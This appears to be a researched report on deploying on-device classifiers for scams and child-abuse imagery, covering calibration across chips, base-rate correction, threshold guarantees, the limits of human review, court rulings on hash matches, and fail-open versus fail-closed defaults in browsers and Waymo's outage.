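Even identical weights can give different results, because chips and software libraries round numbers differently. *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026) ran the same 8-bit image classifier on pairs of processors. When both processors used the same low-level arithmetic routine, they agreed on all 1,000 test images. With different routines, they agreed on 958 to 965. An ordinary processor and a specialized AI chip agreed on 939, but they also used different scales for rounding.

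Scores can also differ when the labels match. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), two ways of running a small full-precision model on the same processor gave different scores for all 1,000 images but the same label every time. The 8-bit version gave identical scores on all the machines tested. However, *MLVC* (2026) found no two graphics or AI chips with identical outputs, even for a simple 8-bit model.

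The cause may be image decoding rather than the model. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), phones from Huawei and Xiaomi gave different predictions than phones from three other brands did for the same photos. The difference disappeared when the photos were PNGs instead of JPEGs, so it apparently came from how the phones decoded JPEGs.

Most of these differences are small and affect only items close to the threshold. A company should still measure calibration for each combination of model and chip and, if necessary, give each its own threshold.

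### What a score of 0.99 means when real cases are rare

Developers often train on equal numbers of scam and innocent messages, because a model that saw one scam in 10,000 messages would have few scams to learn from. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that the model's probabilities then reflect the proportions in the training data, so developers have to correct them with Bayes' rule.

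The correction is easiest with odds, the probability of a real case divided by the probability of an innocent one:

true odds = odds from the score × (real odds in use / real odds in training)

A score of 0.99 gives odds of 99 to 1 for a model trained on balanced data, where the odds of a real case were 1 to 1. If one item in 10,000 is real in deployment, the odds before scoring are 1 to 9,999. The true odds for an item that scores 0.99 are therefore 99/9,999, or about 0.0099, which is a probability of about 1 percent.

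| Score after balanced training | True probability if 1 item in 10,000 is real |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 50% |

An escalation threshold of 0.005 on the true probability corresponds to about 0.98 on this model's score. If the designers applied 0.005 directly to the score, the phone would escalate items with a true probability as low as one in two million.

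The most important scores are now crowded just below 1. Some phones compute in a 16-bit format that has no number between about 0.9995 and 1, so the scores for a true probability of 50 percent and for near certainty both round to 1. Developers can avoid this by setting the threshold on the logit, where the correction subtracts a constant, here 9.2. Temperature scaling cannot replace this subtraction, because it rescales the logits instead of shifting them.

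The correction requires the base rate. If one item in 1,000 is real, a score of 0.99 means a 9 percent chance that the item is real, and if one in 100,000 is real, it means a 0.1 percent chance. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) estimates the constant from a labeled pilot sample by shifting the logits until the average score equals the observed share of real cases. With a base rate of one in 10,000, a random pilot of 100,000 items would contain only about ten real cases, so the estimate would be rough.

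The correction also assumes that real and innocent items look the same in use as they did in training. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) therefore recommends testing on data from the new environment even after correcting for its base rate.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

*Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* reports that designers of systems that split work between a device and a server often set the confidence threshold equal to the accuracy they want. This works only if the model is calibrated. It is safer to set the threshold by counting errors on test items, without relying on what the score is supposed to mean.

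Suppose a company wants to show with 95 percent confidence that its classifier flags fewer than one innocent item in a million. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance of testing *n* independent innocent items without an error would be (1 − 0.000001)^*n*. The company needs enough items to push this chance down to 5 percent:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 2,996,000

This requires about three million innocent items with no errors, about 4.7 million with one error, or about 7.8 million with three.

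Such a test is feasible, and Apple ran a far larger one. At 50 milliseconds per photo, one phone could process three million photos in about 42 hours. Finding photos that are certainly innocent is harder. If real cases were as common as in Microsoft's 2024 data, three million unchecked items would include about eight real cases, so someone would have to examine everything the classifier flagged.

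If the company tries many thresholds on the same data and keeps the best, that threshold may have done well by luck. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) avoids this by setting the threshold at a particular rank among the scores of innocent items. With three million innocent items, that is the highest score. With more, the company can ignore a few of the highest scores and set a lower threshold, which catches more real cases.

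Conformal risk control is a related method with a weaker promise. As *CARE* (2026) sets out the theorem, one picks the lowest threshold for which

(errors on *n* test items + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target rate

Testing 999,999 innocent items without an error is enough to guarantee an error rate of at most one in a million, but only on average over all the test samples the company might have drawn. The particular threshold it sets may have a higher error rate.

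Escalation also needs a limit on misses, because nobody reviews the cases that the phone drops. If the prefilter catches all 59 real cases in a test, the same calculation gives 95 percent confidence that its miss rate is below 5 percent. A company therefore needs far less data to certify the prefilter's miss rate than to show that a flag alone justifies a report.

### When the guarantee fails

All these guarantees assume that the test items and future items are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Three million photos from 300 people would violate this assumption if the classifier makes repeated mistakes about the same person. A sample of cases that reviewers have already handled would also violate it, because the phone selected those cases for their high scores. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) shows that such selection breaks the ordinary guarantee and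 that a special method is needed.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how much the assumption matters. They used 200 labeled examples to choose thresholds for simulated detectors. When they picked a threshold with at most 5 percent errors on those examples, the error rate on new data exceeded 5 percent in 49 to 73 percent of trials. Thresholds with a proper confidence bound never exceeded their limits in these trials. But when the new data came from groups missing from the examples, thresholds with the bound exceeded their limits in up to 30 percent of trials, although the method was designed to keep this to at most 10 percent.

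Zhou and Wang found the same weakness in a detector of AI-generated images. At the same threshold, fakes made up at most 2 percent of the images accepted as real when they came from the generators BigGAN and GLIDE, but 23 to 30 percent when they came from Midjourney and VQDM. In the simulations, setting the threshold for the hardest known group largely restored the guarantee but reduced the share of cases the detector could decide by itself from 62 to 2 percent.

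*Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026) warns that an overall rate can also hide a much higher rate for a minority of users. If all users have the same number of photos, and a classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000 photos from 1 percent of users and none from anyone else, the overall rate is still one in a million.

The data also change after release. Scammers adopt new wording, a software update changes how the camera processes photos, or a new fraud raises the base rate. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* notes that the reliability of confidence-based routing under such shifts "remains largely unexplored". A server can detect some of these changes from the cases it receives. If reviewers used to confirm 30 percent of the cases with a certain score and now confirm 10 percent, the scores have drifted. But the server gets no such information about the cases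 that phones drop unless the phones also send a random sample of them, which reduces privacy.

A bound of one in a million applies only when innocent photos arrive by chance, so it does not hold against an adversary. Someone who finds or makes a harmless picture that the classifier flags can send it to a million people, and each copy will produce an error.

### Recalibrating the score or only ranking with it

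Supporters of recalibration have good evidence that it takes little effort. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) described temperature scaling as the simplest and fastest method it tested and "often the most effective". *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites later work in which researchers successfully recalibrated quantized models, which suggests that the distortion is systematic. In an extreme case, the scores were badly wrong after Khan and Tiwari's layer deletion, but a one-number correction removed most of the error on familiar data.

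A more cautious approach uses scores only to rank cases, and reviewers take as many from the top as they can handle. This doesn't require a correct base rate or temperature, because neither correction changes the order of a yes-or-no classifier's scores. However, ranking is hard to do on phones because each phone has only its own user's cases. A company would have to collect everyone's scores to rank them together, and it could not fairly compare scores from different models and chips. Ranking also sets no minimum score, so on a day without any real cases, reviewers would still receive their full quota of innocent people's messages. The mammography results show that compression can also damage the ranking itself.

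In practice a phone needs a fixed threshold, and recalibration is good enough to set one for escalation because moderate errors cost little. At the earlier costs of $5 for a review and $1,000 for a miss, review breaks even at a probability of 0.005. Reviewing a case with a true probability of 0.0025 wastes $2.50 on average, and dropping one with a true probability of 0.01 costs $5 more on average than reviewing it. Acting without review required a probability of 0.9995. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a model trained on balanced classes would need a score of about 0.99999995 to reach that limit, and none of these studies tested calibration anywhere near that level.

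## Whether the reviewer really decides

Nobody has shown that a phone's score is reliable enough to act on without review, so most designs rely on a second stage to catch the phone's mistakes. This stage is often a person with a long queue of flagged items. The more often that person rejects wrong flags, the better they protect innocent people.

### What a second opinion does to precision

In the earlier example based on Microsoft's 2024 volume, a classifier flagged 26,000 real cases and 960,000 innocent items, so only 2.6 percent of its flags were right. Suppose that a reviewer confirms 95 percent of the real cases and 1 percent of the innocent ones. That makes 24,700 correct confirmations and 9,600 wrong ones:

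24,700 / (24,700 + 9,600) ≈ 72 percent

The reviewer has removed 99 percent of the false flags, yet more than a quarter of the confirmed items are still innocent. The reviewer has also dropped 1,300 real cases. Catching those as well would raise precision only to 73 percent, whereas the rate of wrong confirmations makes a large difference:

| Innocent items the reviewer wrongly confirms | Wrong confirmations | Precision after review |
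|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 960 | 96% |
| 1% | 9,600 | 72% |
| 5% | 48,000 | 34% |
| 10% | 96,000 | 20% |

The calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to misjudge any innocent item. But the pictures that fool a classifier may also fool a person. Suppose that 5 percent of the innocent items, or 48,000 pictures, look like abuse to both the classifier and the reviewer, as a parent's medical photo of a child might. Suppose also that the reviewer confirms half of them. Even if the reviewer confirms only 1 percent of the rest, wrong confirmations rise to about 33,000 and precision falls to 43 percent.

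Adding a second reviewer does not necessarily solve this. If each reviewer wrongly confirmed 1 percent of innocent items and their mistakes were independent, only 96 innocent items would pass both, and precision would exceed 99 percent. If they make the same mistakes about the lookalikes, 24,000 of those pictures pass both, and precision is only 49 percent.

Different kinds of check can also miss the same thing. In Apple's plan for iCloud Photos, neither the second hash nor the human review would have shown why someone took a picture.

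### How people defer to machines and miss rare cases

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested it with 27 radiologists, who rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent.

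In an older experiment, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, while students without it responded 97 percent of the time. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. A reviewer who confirms a classifier's false flag makes the same kind of mistake.

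People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in 10 did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did. After a later series of experiments, Wolfe's group attributed the effect to a shift in how readily people say they see a target, not to poorer eyesight.

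The cases a reviewer overlooks therefore depend on the first stage's precision. If 2.6 percent of flags are right, real cases are rare, and a tired reviewer will tend to dismiss them. If more than 99 percent are right, as Google reports for its hash matching, innocent items are rare, so the reviewer gets used to confirming flags and may miss the one picture in 200 that was wrongly flagged. Improving the classifier can thus make reviewers worse at catching its remaining mistakes. These experiments used luggage, cockpits and mammograms, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect in content moderation than for its size.

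Human review helps most where the person is better at the task than the machine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A reviewer with no more information than the model may be worse at the task than the model, particularly as models improve.

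### Whether a reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human review can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that the evidence suggests people cannot do the oversight these policies require. The policies therefore give agencies a false sense of security about adopting faulty algorithms. They also let agencies blame the reviewer for errors and let vendors say that their software only gave advice.

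Some policies demand "meaningful" review, which usually means that the person can overrule the algorithm and understands how it works. Green doubts that this is enough, because people who meet both conditions still follow bad advice and reject good advice. Time pressure adds to the problem. Green told the Financial Times, in a comment that Hindi (2025) repeats in *Green*, that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

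If the classifier would run anyway, weak review is better than none. Even a reviewer who wrongly confirms 10 percent of innocent items prevents 864,000 of the 960,000 false reports in the example. But no company would send police reports that were 97 percent wrong, so having reviewers may make a company willing to turn on a classifier it would otherwise leave off. In that case, the remaining 96,000 false reports are a new harm compared with not scanning.

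In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that people in automated systems have other jobs besides correcting errors, such as slowing a process down, giving reasons for a decision or treating the person affected with dignity. A reviewer who is poor at spotting mistakes could still be worth having for one of these jobs. But they acknowledge that lawmakers often add a human without deciding what the human is for.

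Green's evidence also concerns government tools, many of which predict things no reviewer can check, such as future crime. A moderator can often see at once that a picture shows a birthday cake. Green's argument is weaker for such pictures and stronger for those whose meaning depends on who took them and why.

Green would require an agency to present evidence that its reviewers can do their job, and to get public approval, before adopting an algorithm. The first requirement suits private companies too. It would prevent them from assuming the 1 percent rate of wrong confirmations that the favorable arithmetic depends on.

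### What appeals reveal

The best public data on mistakes that survive the whole process come from users who objected. The European Commission collected these figures for EU users, covering decisions about child sexual abuse:

| Company | Year | Appeals | Decisions reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (items) | 2023 | 254,500 | 11,600 | 4.6% |
| Meta (items) | 2024 | 76,900 | 1,800 | 2.3% |
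| Google (accounts) | 2023 | 297 | 10 | 3.4% |
| Google (accounts) | 2024 | 216 | 19 | 8.8% |
| Yubo (accounts) | 2023 | 1,159 | about 50 | 4% |
| Yubo (accounts) | 2024 | 31 | 0 | 0% |

Meta's users appealed about 7 percent of the items it acted on in 2023 and 5 percent in 2024. Reversals fell from 11,600 to 1,800, partly because Meta acted on less than half as many items in 2024. The share of appeals that succeeded also halved. This could be because Meta made fewer mistakes or because the staff who handle appeals became less willing to overrule a colleague, and the figures don't show which.

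Google's numbers are smaller but more informative. Its reviewers declined to confirm 10 flagged items in 2024, yet Google reinstated 19 accounts on appeal. If all 19 were among the 503 accounts it reported that year, Google reinstated nearly 4 percent of the accounts it reported, about seven times the 0.54 percent of automatic flags that reviewers rejected. Some of the 19 may not have been among them, because appeals could concern older suspensions or hacked accounts. But the comparison suggests that counting only what reviewers reject understates a system's mistakes.

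No user in the data took a complaint to court. People accused of such a crime may be too ashamed or frightened to fight, so a low number of appeals is not good evidence of accuracy.

Google and Yubo told the European Commission that they give reviewers special training or regular recertification and check the quality of their verdicts. Google also said that in 2023 a person reviewed every possible new abuse image before the company reported it, while reviewers only "audited" the hash matches. Meta said it has an alert for large clusters of flags. No company published how often its reviewers wrongly confirm an innocent item.

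### A father's medical photos and a flood of tips

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone automatically backed them up to Google. Google's software, which looks for new abuse images as well as known ones, flagged the photos. A reviewer judged them abusive, and Google closed the father's account and reported him. He lost his email, photos and phone number. Kashmir Hill reported the story in the New York Times in August 2022.

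Police obtained a warrant for his data, investigated and found that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account. It said its reviewers had not noticed a rash or redness in the photos, and mentioned another video in the account that showed a child in bed with an unclothed woman. The father supposed it was an innocent family moment. Hill also described a father in Houston with a very similar story.

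The reviewer in this case did what a careful reviewer would do with only a picture. The nurse's message would have explained the photos, but looking for it would have meant reading the family's correspondence. The police had that context and reached the opposite conclusion. Google's refusal to reverse its decision is harder to excuse than the original mistake, because by then it could have had the result of the police investigation.

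In July 2025, the BBC reported on three people whom Instagram had banned for supposedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored their accounts after journalists asked about them. An appeal process that works best for people with a journalist's help is a weak safeguard, although three cases are too few to show how common such bans are.

Weak review also burdens the police. At a trial in New Mexico in March 2026, state officials called many of Meta's tips "trash". Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, blamed federal reporting law for the excess tips (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). The jury found Meta liable for 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million (Fortune, 2026). The case covered child endangerment more broadly, so the verdict does not settle who was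 right about the tips.

Sinha's explanation has some support in the law. Companies must report an "apparent" violation once they know of it, and the government can fine those that knowingly and willfully fail to. In *United States v. Lowers* (2026), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, read "apparent" to include pictures that may or may not show abuse. A reviewer who rejects a real case can therefore expose the company to a fine, while one who confirms a doubtful case mostly burdens the user and the police.

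### Whether police may open a file that nobody has viewed

American courts have had to decide whether it matters legally that a person reviewed a file, because companies sometimes send the police files that no employee has opened. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private parties. Under the private search doctrine, if a private party has already searched something, police may repeat that search without a warrant as long as they do not go further. The dispute is about whether an automatic match counts as a search of the file.

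In 2015 Google's software matched four email attachments belonging to Luke Wilson with images that its employees had classified as abuse. Google reported the attachments without anyone opening them. An officer in San Diego opened them without a warrant, then described them in applications for warrants to search Wilson's email and home. The searches turned up thousands of abuse images.

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit vacated Wilson's conviction because the officer had viewed files that nobody at Google had viewed, and had learned what the pictures showed, which was more than Google's report contained. The government could not rely on a Google employee having once seen the same image in someone else's account, because Fourth Amendment rights are personal. A California state court had reached the opposite result about the same four files.

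The Second Circuit took a similar view to *Wilson* in *United States v. Maher* (2024), as did the Fourth Circuit in *Lowers* in March 2026. In *Lowers*, Google had reported 156 matched files after opening only 31, and a detective opened at least three of the others without a warrant. The Fourth Circuit called this an unconstitutional search, noting that the record contained no evidence of how accurate Google's hashing was or how reliably its reviewers recognized abuse. It still let the prosecution use the evidence found later at the defendant's home, because its connection to the illegal search was too remote.

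Other courts accept a match as sufficient. In July 2026 the Eleventh Circuit sided with the Fifth and Sixth Circuits in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026). It asked whether police could be virtually certain of finding nothing important that the company did not already know, and concluded that they could, because a hash is computed from the file's own data and a computer is less likely than a person to mistake one file for another. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026) describes a similar ruling by Wisconsin's highest court in January 2026, about a file that Snapchat's software had flagged. The defendant, Michael Gasper, asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear an appeal, according to its docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026).

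*Brillhart* is persuasive for exact hashes, which change if a single bit of the file changes, but less so for perceptual hashes, which match pictures that are merely similar. Snapchat used PhotoDNA, which is perceptual, and Google said in its statement in *Lowers* that its system finds "exact or very similar" images. The Eleventh Circuit's evidence for the accuracy of hashing included an error rate of one in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel questioned the origin of the same figure for PhotoDNA.

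A classifier for new images would have even less support. In *Brillhart*, an employee had at least seen the same image before, and the court left open whether a private search needs any human involvement. Nobody at the company would have seen a new image, and a score of 0.98 is far from virtual certainty when the base rate is low.

In some cases the company's terms of service could make this question irrelevant. In a May 2026 opinion, available on FindLaw, the Seventh Circuit held that Adam Blocker had consented to a search by accepting Dropbox's terms. It acknowledged that three other appeals courts seem to disagree. The following month, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone user's location history from Google. Blocker relies on that decision in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari, Blocker v. United States* (2026),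 where he asks the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling against him.

Under these rulings, when a company's employee opens a flagged file, the user gains some protection against a false report but loses the protection of a warrant, since police may then look at the same file without one. If nobody opens it, police in much of the country have to persuade a judge first. The judge then becomes an extra reviewer, but may not be well informed. In *Wilson*, the officer's warrant application did not explain how Google had identified the pictures.

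### What makes review real

A reviewer needs information the classifier lacked, such as the sender's record in a suspected scam case or the user's explanation of a flagged family photo.

**Time.** At $30 an hour, a budget of $5 per case pays for ten minutes of review. Checking all 986,000 flags in the example at that pace would take about 94 full-time reviewers, while five could do it at 30 seconds per flag. The shorter reviews would save over $4 million a year, but a reviewer cannot establish in 30 seconds why a parent took a photo.

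The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment saw the supposed AI rating before giving their own. To keep a reviewer's judgment independent of the classifier's score, a company can hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a decision. It can also mix in pictures that the classifier did not flag, so that being in the queue is no longer evidence against a picture.

Yubo's moderators took no action on 13 percent of automatic flags in 2024, which suggests that they were not simply confirming every flag. A rejection rate close to zero could mean that the classifier is excellent or that reviewers confirm flags whether or not they are right. Managers who count only missed abuse will push reviewers toward confirming flags, so they should count wrongful confirmations too.

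Someone other than the original reviewer should decide an appeal, and should see the user's explanation and the outcome of any investigation. The people who set the threshold should also learn of reversals. If the police find the user innocent, a new review should start automatically.

**Planted test cases.** Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags to keep screeners alert. A company could similarly plant harmless pictures among its flags. If a reviewer correctly rejects 299 of them in a row, the company can be 95 percent confident that the reviewer wrongly confirms fewer than 1 percent of pictures of that kind. The set has to include difficult pictures, because correctly rejecting 299 beach photos is little evidence of how a reviewer handles medical ones. In a queue where only about 0.5 percent of flags are innocent, planting five harmless items for every 100 flags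 would also raise that share to about 5 percent. Wolfe's group found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback reduced misses afterward.

### What reviewers and users pay

Looking at images of abuse all day harms some reviewers. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Careful review adds to the harm because it requires more viewings. In the example, one reviewer per flag means 26,000 viewings of real abuse, and a second look at everything the first reviewer confirmed adds 24,700 more. Blurring pictures or removing the color can make them less distressing, but it can also hide the rash that would have shown a photo was medical.

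A company can reasonably spare its reviewers from viewing exact copies of pictures that trained staff have already examined, because another viewing adds little accuracy. This reasoning does not apply to new pictures or loose perceptual matches, which nobody has judged yet.

Searching for context can make a reviewer more accurate, but it exposes more of each family's private life. Companies could limit the exposure by opening the surrounding messages only when the picture alone is doubtful, or by asking the user for an explanation before closing an account. A question from Google might have cleared the father in San Francisco within a day. Asking would also warn a real offender, so the company would have to preserve the evidence first.

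## What to do when the reviewer cannot be reached

A device may be unable to get an answer from a reviewer because it has no signal, the server is down, or the reviewers have more cases than they can handle. If the device is not allowed to decide alone, it needs instructions for what to do until an answer arrives. It can let the action proceed, block it, hold it for a limited time, or allow it within limits. A payment terminal does the last of these when the banks' default action codes permit a small offline purchase.

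Choosing among these options is a decision about how to treat people. A designer who sets phones to block everything they cannot get checked has refused every such case before seeing any of them.

### Safe for whom

The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included fail-safe defaults in their 1975 list of principles for protecting information in computers. Under this principle, a system denies access unless a rule permits it. They argued that a mistake in a rule that grants permission tends to keep out someone who should get in, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that excludes people tends to let someone in, perhaps without anyone noticing.

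Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* gives the example of a store's emergency exit, which people inside can use to leave but outsiders cannot use to enter. If the power fails during a fire, the door must still open from the inside. Locking it would protect the goods but trap the people, so a designer has to know what the door is protecting before choosing a default. The same applies to a classifier that cannot reach its reviewer, since refusing an unverified login protects the account, but refusing an unverified emergency call could kill the caller.

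The argument about complaints is also weaker during an outage, because a user whose phone has wrongly blocked something notices at once but may be unable to reach anyone who can fix it.

### What browsers learned from certificate checks

Browsers have long faced this choice. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. If someone steals the key, the organization that issued the certificate can revoke it. While a page was loading, browsers used to ask the issuer whether the certificate had been revoked, so they depended on a distant server's answer, just as a phone does when it escalates.

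When a browser cannot find out whether a certificate has been revoked, it can reject the certificate (hard-fail, or failing closed) or accept it (soft-fail, or failing open). Adam Langley, an engineer who worked on Chrome, reported in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014) that every browser failed open. One reason was hotel Wi-Fi. The login page often needs a certificate, but the network blocks the issuer's server until the guest has logged in, so a browser that failed closed could never get online. Another reason was that, if browsers failed closed, an attacker could make many websites unreachable at once by overwhelming one issuer's server.

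Ordinary failures were common too:

- Mozilla found around the time of Firefox 41, in 2015, that about 15 percent of checks timed out.
- Mozilla's *CRLite* (2020) gives a rate of 9.9 percent for a test version of Firefox over about a month. In those cases users typically waited a full second and got no answer.
- Insufficient Coffee (2020) puts the rate above 7 percent even for users of Firefox's beta version, who tend to have better connections than average.

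At a 7 percent failure rate, a browser that failed closed would block three or four of the 50 new sites someone might open in a day. Mozilla once wanted Firefox to fail closed "to the greatest extent possible", according to its *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*.

But failing open made the check nearly useless against the attackers it was meant to stop. To exploit a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic, for instance with a fake Wi-Fi hotspot, and can then block the revocation check too. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Chrome soon stopped making most of these checks. Edge followed in 2018, and Microsoft's *Enable online OCSP/CRL checks* explains that they "don't provide a significant security benefit".

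Langley made an exception for signed programs. A criminal who emails someone a program usually cannot cut that person's connection, so a check that fails open still catches most of these attacks. Scam messages are similar, since a scammer in another country can't take the recipient's phone offline. But a thief holding the phone can take it offline, and so can its owner. Failing open is acceptable for warnings that protect the owner from distant strangers, but weak for checks that the person with the phone wants to avoid.

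### How suspicious silence is

Whether to fail open or closed depends partly on how often the connection fails by accident. Let *b* be the share of cases that are dangerous and *t* the share of innocent checks that get no answer. If attackers always block the check, the probability that an unanswered case is dangerous is

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*t*)

Suppose one case in 100,000 is dangerous. If checks fail for 7 percent of innocent cases, a case whose check fails has about one chance in 7,000 of being dangerous, and blocking all such cases would be absurd. If checks fail for only one innocent case in 10,000, the chance rises to one in 11, and blocking becomes reasonable for anything valuable.

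This helps explain why companies still use failing closed internally. text/plain's *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge* (2022) describes an optional setting that blocks a site when the revocation check gets no answer, but only for certificates that trace back to the company's own authority rather than a public one. The company can run a reliable server on its own network, and its own staff bear the consequences if it fails. Tenable's *Ensure 'Require online OCSP/CRL checks for local trust anchors'* recommends the setting for Chrome and warns that if the server goes down, nobody can open those sites. A saboteur could therefore stop the company's work by attacking that one server.

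### Sending the answer before anyone needs it

Browser makers avoided much of the problem by sending users lists of revoked certificates in advance. An attacker then has to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, rather than just block an online check during the attack.

The difficulty was size, since by 2025 there were about four million revoked certificates, and Chrome's daily list covered about 35,000 of them. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes a compressed list that covers all the revocations published in public certificate logs and uses about 300 kilobytes of data a day, half as much as Chrome's. Firefox updates the compressed list every 12 hours. As the list's share of revocation checks grew from zero to 80 percent, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56 to 40 milliseconds. Mozilla then decided to turn off online checks for ordinary certificates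 from Firefox 142. This also improves privacy, because issuers no longer learn which sites people visit.

Another solution is to let approval expire. ISRG, the nonprofit behind the free certificate service Let's Encrypt, planned certificates that last six days and contain no address for checking revocation. If someone steals the key, the certificate expires within days, even if no browser checks whether it was revoked. A company could limit a classifier's authority in the same way, for example by letting a phone hide suspected scams only for a few days after it last contacted the server.

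Verdicts can be sent to a phone in advance only for items someone has already judged, such as a known scam site or virus, so this method cannot cover new items such as a family photo the owner takes later.

### Time limits in Chrome and Defender

Google's Safe Browsing has a series of fallbacks. In its main mode, the browser sends part of a hash of the web address to the server. Google's *Real Time Mode* specifies that if this request fails, the result is "UNSURE" and the browser checks a list stored on the device. That list contains only the first four bytes of each hash, so the browser has to ask the server to confirm any match. If that request also fails, the procedure in Google's *Local List Mode* returns "SAFE".

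A browser that is completely cut off from the server will open a page that matches its own list of dangerous sites, unless it has a recent answer from the server saved. This follows from the rule that the device may not judge a page dangerous on its own. A match is also weaker evidence than it seems. Four bytes of a hash allow about 4.3 billion values, so with a million entries on the list, a harmless page would match by accident about once in 4,300 tries.

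The fallback is more useful when only part of the system is down. Real-time checks pass through another company's privacy server, and if Chrome can't reach that server, it can still use the local list and confirm matches with Google. Google (2024) reported that devices updated this list every 30 to 60 minutes, while most unsafe sites exist for less than ten minutes. Even if Google immediately discovered a site that existed for ten minutes, a list updated every 30 minutes would cover on average only a sixth of that time, and one updated hourly would cover a twelfth.

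Chrome's on-device phishing classifier also fails open. In the source code of Chromium, the open-source project Chrome is based on, the final verdict starts as "not phishing" and changes only if the server replies that the page is phishing. A user whose browser can't reach the server gets no warning from this check, however high the local score.

| Check | How long it can delay the user | If no answer comes |
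|---|---|---|
| Safe Browsing, local list | 5 seconds | The page loads |
| Safe Browsing, real time | No delay, since the page loads meanwhile | The browser uses the local list |
| Firefox's online certificate check in 2020 | About 1 second | The page loads |
| Defender's cloud check | 10 seconds, or up to 60 if an administrator extends it | The file runs |
| Required check of a company's own certificates | Until the server answers | The site stays blocked |

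The five-second limit comes from Chromium's *How Safe Browsing Lookup Interacts with Navigation*. Defender's limit is longer, probably because a malicious program can do more damage than a web page and people open new programs less often. Tenable's *Microsoft Defender AV must enable extended cloud check*, a check based on US Defense Department guidance, requires the full 50 extra seconds. The extra time helps when the server is slow, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has cut the connection and can wait a minute.

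Systems that fail open should count how often they do so, because users rarely notice when a check doesn't happen. Mozilla had to collect data from browsers to learn how many certificate checks failed, and an older version of Chromium recorded whether each safety check had timed out.

### When every device asks at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited.

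More than 1,500 cars stalled, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA). People had to retrieve at least 63 by hand, and one stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline. Waymo said in March 2026 that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If all 70 had been working and each request had taken 30 seconds, they could have answered 140 a minute. If 1,500 cars had requested help at once, the last would have waited nearly 11 minutes.

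Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The cars stopped and requested help when unsure, as cautious designers usually want, but a stopped car is safe only if it is out of the way. Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, added that some taxis were blocking others, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order, which is hard if they handle each car separately.

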